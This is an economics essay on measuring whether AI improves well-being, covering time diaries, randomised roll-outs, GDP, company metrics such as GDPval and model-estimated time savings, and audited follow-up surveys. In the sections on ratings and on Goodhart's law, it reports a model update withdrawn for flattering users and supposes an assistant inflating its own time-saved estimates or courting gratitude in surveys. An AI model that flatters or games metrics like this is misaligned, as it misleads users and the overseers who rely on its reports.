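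Time diaries would need only a short addition, in which interviewers ask whether the respondent used AI during each activity and how they felt while doing it. In a survey of 8,000 people, two extra minutes each would take fewer than 270 hours of interviewing, plus the cost of testing the questions. The answers would suit the time-use accounts that Coyle and Nakamura have proposed, whereas the expert group's list of indicators covers only time spent on unpaid work. The questions would also fit an official framework, since IISD's *Expert Group on Well-being Measurement Proposes Work Programme for 2026* reports that a UN group of statisticians counts the digital environment among the things any measure of well-being has to cover. The diaries would miss AI that people don't notice, such as the system that ranks their feed.

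An account of security and fraud would list, for each year, what households and firms spend on protection, how many attacks they face and what they still lose. Harper's list of thematic accounts for the new SNA covers unpaid household work, health, education and human capital, but not security. European Union countries already report spending on environmental protection separately, which is a good precedent. Some of the data already exist in the UK Home Office's estimates of the cost of crime and in the Crime Survey for England and Wales, which asks the public about fraud, including cases that nobody reported to the police.

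This account would probably be the most expensive of the four to set up, because companies don't usually record which threat a security purchase was meant to stop. Separating AI fraud from other fraud would be harder still, since victims rarely know whether a scammer used AI. Even without that separation, a table showing protection spending and losses rising together would correct the impression that growth in spending on security software makes people better off.

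Randomised access is the only option that can show AI's effects. Governments rarely install a new system everywhere at once, so they could draw lots to decide which job centres or clinics get it first. HM Treasury already suggests pilots and phased roll-outs where a policy's effects are uncertain. Randomly choosing areas, then giving the tool to a different share of people in each, would also show whether those who have it gain at the expense of those who don't. Crépon, Duflo and colleagues found that this happened with job-search help in France.

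The main cost is the size of the sample. A standard rule of thumb for a trial with an 80% chance of detecting an effect is:

People needed in each group = 16 × (standard deviation of answers / size of effect)²

If life satisfaction has a standard deviation of two points, a trial needs about 6,400 people in each group to detect a rise of 0.1 points. Randomising offices instead of individuals can easily double the total, to around 25,000, because people who use the same office tend to be alike. A rise of 0.1 points is a large effect. A tool that costs £20 a month pays for itself if it raises satisfaction by only 0.018 points, but a trial would need about 190,000 people in each group to detect that.

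Life satisfaction is therefore not enough on its own, even in a trial. The researchers would also have to measure outcomes that the tool could affect more directly, such as how long people wait for an appointment, whether they get the benefits they are owed and how lonely they feel. In a staggered roll-out, the comparison also ends when the last office gets the tool, so slow effects, such as staff losing skills, could appear too late to measure.

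### The case for leaving GDP alone

None of these options requires changing GDP, and there are good reasons to leave it alone. Finance ministries and central banks need a record of what an economy produces and sells. Governments can tax wages and sales but not consumer surplus. Adding the Stanford group's $172 billion estimate of consumer surplus from AI to US GDP would lower the ratio of public debt to GDP by about 0.6% without making the debt easier to repay. It would also bring disagreements about valuation surveys into GDP, which people trust because it leaves out most such judgements.

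Harper argues that critics of GDP ignore the rest of the national accounts: "The first step Beyond GDP is well inside the 2025 SNA!" A government worried that AI's gains are going to a few people could start by publishing the income of each tenth of households as prominently as GDP. The UN experts also want to keep GDP and report other measures beside it.

In *Countries Need to Look Beyond GDP*, Jakobsdóttir and Sturgeon (2026), former leaders of Iceland and Scotland, write that governments use GDP, a measure of output, in ways its architects never intended. They point out that GDP doesn't rise when a patient sees a doctor in days instead of months, which an AI booking system might achieve. International lenders also rely on GDP-based measures to classify countries and decide who gets cheap loans.

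If governments use GDP only to measure output, they therefore need other timely measures for their other decisions. GDP comes out every quarter, but several of the 31 indicators come out two to four years late. A minister deciding this year whether to expand an AI service will have this year's GDP figures, but some well-being figures will date from before many people had used such a service.

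## Measures that AI companies could use

AI companies are better placed than any statistical office to find out whether AI helps people. They have records of conversations, and they can turn on a feature for a random group of users or survey millions of people in a day. But most figures they publish measure how much people use AI or how capable it is. Few measure whether users end up better off, and almost none measure the effects on anyone else.

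### Users, messages and tokens

ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of whom pay, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, which cites Bloomberg. OpenAI counts anyone who sent a message in the past seven days as active, so someone who asked for one recipe counts as much as someone who talked to ChatGPT every night.

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) tracks how use changes after people sign up. OpenAI sampled 0.1% of users who had opened accounts between October 2025 and May 2026, and compared their messages over the latest 28 days with their first 28. After six months, people sent 50% more messages a day and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The task count can't fall, because it includes every kind of task a person has tried, even those they tried once and never went back to. OpenAI presents these trends as AI "benefiting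 a large swath of humanity", but the message count would also rise if people were finding it harder to stop.

OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) counts business customers' requests to the company's strongest reasoning models. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026) reports that weekly requests to these models rose 3.5-fold per active user between April and November, while requests to all models rose 1.4-fold. Most of the increase therefore came from a switch to stronger models.

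Companies can also measure output, such as the number of tokens their models generate. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues report in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the median OpenAI employee in a legal role generated 13 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, and the median researcher more than 50 times as many. These counts don't measure whether the extra output was useful. Revenue is a little better, since it shows that someone thought the service was worth its price, but it leaves out free users and includes payments from people who use the service for fraud.

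### Scores on professional tasks

OpenAI's main measure of economic capability is a benchmark called GDPval. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues built the benchmark from work by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience, in 44 occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Other professionals in the same field compare the AI's work with the human's without knowing which is which. The score is the share of comparisons that the AI wins or ties. Gizmodo reported a top score of 47.6% on 220 tasks at the launch in 2025, and the best model scored about 74% in a later update.

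Because ties count in the AI's favour, a model exactly as good as the experts would score more than 50%. If graders called a third of the pairs equal and split the rest evenly, it would score 67%. OpenAI also found the models about 100 times faster and cheaper than the experts, but The Decoder points out that this counts only computing time and fees, not the human work of checking the output and fitting it into a larger job.

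GDPval bases its definition of valuable work on GDP. A memo that helps one company take a contract from another can score as well as a memo that prevents an accident, and the benchmark doesn't cover unpaid work such as caring for a parent. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) go further in *GDPx* by choosing the fields where they expect AI to earn the most, including trading and cybersecurity. The best model scores only 12%. A model that got better at beating other traders would score higher, even if its gains were entirely their losses.

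Benchmark scores are a weak guide even to how much people use AI. OpenAI found that departments where a new model had improved more on GDPval tended to increase their use of the company's strongest models faster. The correlation across 19 departments was 0.34, which accounts for about 12% of the variation, and with so few departments the true correlation could be zero.

### Hours that the model says it saved

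Anthropic (2026) estimated time savings in the January edition of its Economic Index, a regular study of how people use Claude. The model itself read a sample of a million conversations and estimated how long each task would take a competent professional alone and how long it took with AI. The averages were 3.1 hours and about 15 minutes. Claude also judged whether each task had succeeded, and put the success rate at 67%. The calculation for one kind of task is:

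Time saved = (hours alone − hours with AI) × success rate

With the average figures, this gives (3.1 − 0.25) × 0.67, or about 1.9 hours a conversation. Anthropic had earlier estimated that AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US productivity growth for a decade. Allowing for failures lowered the estimate to 1.2 points. It fell to 1.0 using data from businesses that connect their own software to Claude, where the success rate was 49%.

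The correction improves the estimate, but it counts a failed task as saving no time, when the user has lost 15 minutes and may lose more finding the mistake. The estimate also assumes that people would otherwise have done the whole task, the same problem as with the analyst's 20-page slide deck. And 19% of the conversations were coursework, where a student who finishes sooner may learn less.

In this method, Claude both does the tasks and estimates the task times. Anthropic checked the method against real software tasks and found that the estimates correlate with actual times. It describes its measures as right in direction but not exact.

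For the June edition, Anthropic (2026) also surveyed users and linked the answers of about 9,700 people to their use of Claude. Most reported gains in the speed (86%), scope (82%) and quality (69%) of their work. The survey left out people with fewer than five recent sessions, so it missed many who had tried Claude and given up. About 30% of respondents worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of US workers, and only 12% were women.

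OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) also relies on workers' own reports. Panto, a software vendor, quotes the report's figure as 40 to 60 minutes saved a day, or roughly three to five hours a week. That is well above the about two hours a week that users report in the independent quarterly survey, though OpenAI's business customers are probably heavier users.

### Ratings and what happens afterwards

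Users can give an answer a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, and companies use these ratings to judge and train models. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because it flattered people too much. The company said that a new training signal based on these user ratings had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Users had liked the new version in small tests before the release.

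The study by Sharma and colleagues, described earlier, is the most thorough published analysis of conversations that people rated well but that may have harmed them. The researchers analyzed more than 500,000 rated conversations, but they could identify actual harm only if the user mentioned it in the same conversation, and most users who had acted on a false belief still held it.

The researchers also checked whether training would favour answers that could distort a user's beliefs or take over a decision. They had a preference model, a program trained to score answers partly on what people prefer, choose among 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to invite such answers. It did about as well as picking at random. In this test, the ratings therefore didn't lead directly to more harmful models, but the training didn't correct the problem either.

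Companies publish much less about what happens in people's lives. In 2025 researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab followed 981 people for four weeks and found that those who used ChatGPT more each day ended up lonelier. But the participants chose how much to use it, so it is unclear whether heavier use caused the loneliness or resulted from it. Anthropic has begun asking what matters to users. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reports that data analysis made up 33.7% of scientists' Claude sessions, although scientists ranked coming up with ideas and gathering data as more important to their results.

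The five tests from the previous section give these results:

| Measure | Free benefits | Offsetting spending | Everyone has the tool | Users misjudge | Traceable to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users, messages, tokens | Counted but not valued | No | No | No | Yes |
| Revenue | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| GDPval | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Estimated time saved | Yes, as hours | No | No | Partly | Partly |
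| User ratings | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Studies of outcomes | Yes | Partly | If whole areas get it | Yes | With a comparison group |

Every routine measure covers only the user, so none can show whether the user's gain only offsets a harm or disappears once everyone has the tool.

### Five customers

Suppose an AI company has five customers in a month. A fraudster uses the assistant to write to his victims and takes $3,000 from them. A compulsive user talks to a companion character until two in the morning and wishes she used it a third as much. By the earlier formula for excess use, she would be better off without it. Two lobbyists, one for taxi firms and one for a ride-hailing company, use the assistant to write to the same councillors about the same vote, and their letters don't change the result. The fifth customer gets a letter in a foreign language translated for free.

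| Customer | Pays | Messages | Hours saved, as estimated | Thumbs-up | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudster | $100 | 3,000 | 60 | 90% | Victims lose $3,000 |
| Compulsive user | $20 | 6,000 | 0 | 95% | She loses sleep |
| Two lobbyists | $200 | 2,000 | 80 | 85% | The vote is unchanged |
| Man with a letter | $0 | 4 | 2 | No rating | He can read his letter |

The company can report $320 of revenue, 11,004 messages, 142 hours saved and excellent ratings. The man with the letter accounts for none of the revenue, four of the messages and two of the hours saved. The lobbyists' memos would score well on a test like GDPval, because graders compare each memo with an expert's and don't consider who is writing for the other side.

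Some of these hours may be valuable. If the lobbyists work less, their 80 hours are a benefit, but if they write more letters, the councillors have more to read. Filters for abuse would also catch some of the fraud. When Anthropic compared countries and US states, it removed conversations flagged as possible safety violations and dropped Wyoming and the Seychelles, where a large part of the traffic was abusive. But the filters could miss a fraudster who asks only for a polite reminder about an unpaid invoice.

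### More code than finished software

Programming offers the best evidence that activity can rise much faster than results. In September 2026 MIT Sloan reported a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. A company that reported only activity could overstate the gain in releases as much as sixfold, and even the 30% includes programs that few people use.

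*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) per developer doubled. The share that the firm later reversed did not rise, which suggests that quality held up. But a developer can meet such a target by splitting one change into two, and if the share of reversals stays the same while pull requests double, the number of reversals also doubles. The study can't show whether customers got better software.

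*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company's employees produce more code, close more sales and process more contracts than before, but that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their AI agents write. Sales are a more direct measure of results than lines of code, though a sale won from a rival is partly the rival's loss.

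### Promises about time spent

OpenAI and Anthropic say they don't want to hold people's attention. In August 2025 OpenAI wrote that it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. In January 2026, when it announced plans for advertising in ChatGPT, it repeated that it does not optimise for time spent. Anthropic says in its principles for Claude that Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is, someone people return to because the friend does them good.

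These statements rule out the crudest target, but OpenAI also said it watches whether people come back daily, weekly or monthly as a sign that ChatGPT is useful, and compulsive users also come back every day. Outsiders can't check how much weight product teams give to return visits, and advertising gives a company a reason to want more of them. A company could let outsiders test its promise by publishing the measures it uses to decide whether to launch a new version.

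### Following people after the conversation

The simplest improvement is to survey a random sample of users a few weeks after a conversation, asking whether the advice turned out to be right, whether they sent the message, and whether they would do the same again. This would catch regret that Sharma and colleagues could see only if users mentioned it in the same chat. A thousand answers are enough to estimate the share of users giving each answer to within about three percentage points. The main risk is that people who had a bad experience stop replying, so the survey should include people who have left the service.

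A company can use a holdout group to test whether a new feature caused a change in its users. It gives the feature, such as a memory or a warmer voice, to everyone except a random 1% of users, then compares the two groups months later. Facebook has kept a random 0.5% of its users free of ads since 2013. After nine years, Brynjolfsson, Collis and other researchers asked 53,166 people, some from this group and some who saw ads, how much money they would want in return for giving up Facebook. The two groups' valuations did not differ significantly.

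AI companies could withhold a feature from some users and compare their life satisfaction with that of other users. Detecting the small gain that would justify a £20-a-month tool takes about 190,000 people in each group. AI companies have enough users to do this. One per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users is 12 million people, so a 5% response rate would give 600,000 answers. However, people without the feature may get it from a rival company. Withholding a tool from scattered individuals also doesn't show what happens when everyone has it, so for job applications or schoolwork the company would have to withhold it from whole cities.

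Anthropic's classifiers already sort conversations into work, coursework and personal use, and into more than 30 kinds of output. Companies could also add a classifier that identifies conversations in which a third party loses if the user succeeds, and report the hours spent on them separately. In the example, this would move 140 of the 142 hours out of the headline figure.

Such a classifier needs a correction for its own mistakes. Suppose 5% of conversations serve a contest and the classifier is right 90% of the time. It will flag 4.5% correctly and another 9.5% by mistake, for a total of 14%. If people check a sample by hand, the company can work out the error rates and recover the true figure:

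True share = (flagged share − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

The corrected estimate is (0.14 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or 5%. The correction works for totals but can't show which conversations the classifier got wrong, so it shouldn't be used to punish users.

Some effects don't appear in a company's logs, so the company would have to ask the people affected. It could ask recruiters whether they would prefer that applicants didn't have the tool, and ask teachers the same about students. Suppose two lobbyists use an AI assistant. Each would want $300 a month to give it up while the other kept it, but would pay $50 a month for both to lose it. A survey of access value would show a benefit of $600 a month, while a survey of existence value would show a loss of $100. Neither figure would include the effect on the councillors they lobby.

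Because the company chooses what to publish, outsiders should check the results. An auditor could agree the questions in advance, analyse the data on the company's secure computers and publish the answers whatever they are. European Union law already requires the largest online platforms to give approved researchers data for studying risks to society. Access on a company's terms gives a weaker check. Michael Wagner, who observed a study of the 2020 US election by academics and Meta, described the arrangement as "independence by permission" because Meta's staff controlled the data and knew far more about it than the academics did.

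### Privacy, money and measures that become targets

Privacy protections hide some of the harms these measures are meant to find. Anthropic's system drops any category of request with fewer than 500 conversations or 250 accounts, so a fraud run from 30 accounts would not appear as a separate category. Lowering the threshold would also reduce ordinary users' privacy. Follow-up surveys are easier to reconcile with privacy because people can agree to take part, and Anthropic's June survey shows that a company can link people's answers to their AI use. But these surveys would miss fraud victims and recipients of AI-written letters, who have no account with the company and have not agreed to take part.

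Commercial incentives are harder to manage. A company that found a tenth of its revenue came from customers whose efforts cancel each other out would gain little by disclosing it, especially if its rivals kept reporting users and hours saved. Even careful research goes through company review before publication. Johnston and colleagues' paper discloses that two of the outside academics who worked on it were paid contractors for OpenAI, and OpenAI's chief financial officer was among its reviewers. A reporting rule that applied to all companies would remove the penalty for being the first to publish bad news.

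People will also disagree about what counts as zero-sum. Two opposing lawyers cancel each other out in one sense, but a court that hears both may reach a better verdict, and the lobbyists may tell the councillors something true about traffic. A company that labelled lobbying as waste would also face accusations of political bias. It would be safer to report the hours spent on contests as a separate category, without subtracting them, and to run experiments that vary how many people have the tool, to measure how much of the gain remains when more people have it.

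The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once officials use it for control. The firm that ordered a doubling of output got twice as many pull requests, and OpenAI's model learned to get thumbs-up ratings by flattering users. Better measures would have the same problem. If bonuses depended on Anthropic's estimate of time saved, a version of Claude that doubled its estimates of how long tasks take a professional would double the figure without saving anyone any time. An assistant could also learn to make people feel grateful when they answer a follow-up survey, whether or not it had helped them.

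Companies can make a survey of users' well-being harder to game by keeping the results out of training and pay decisions, and by letting an auditor change the questions and draw a new sample each time. But product teams make decisions every week, so they would still have to rely on activity and ratings, and would learn only once or twice a year whether those figures had misled them.
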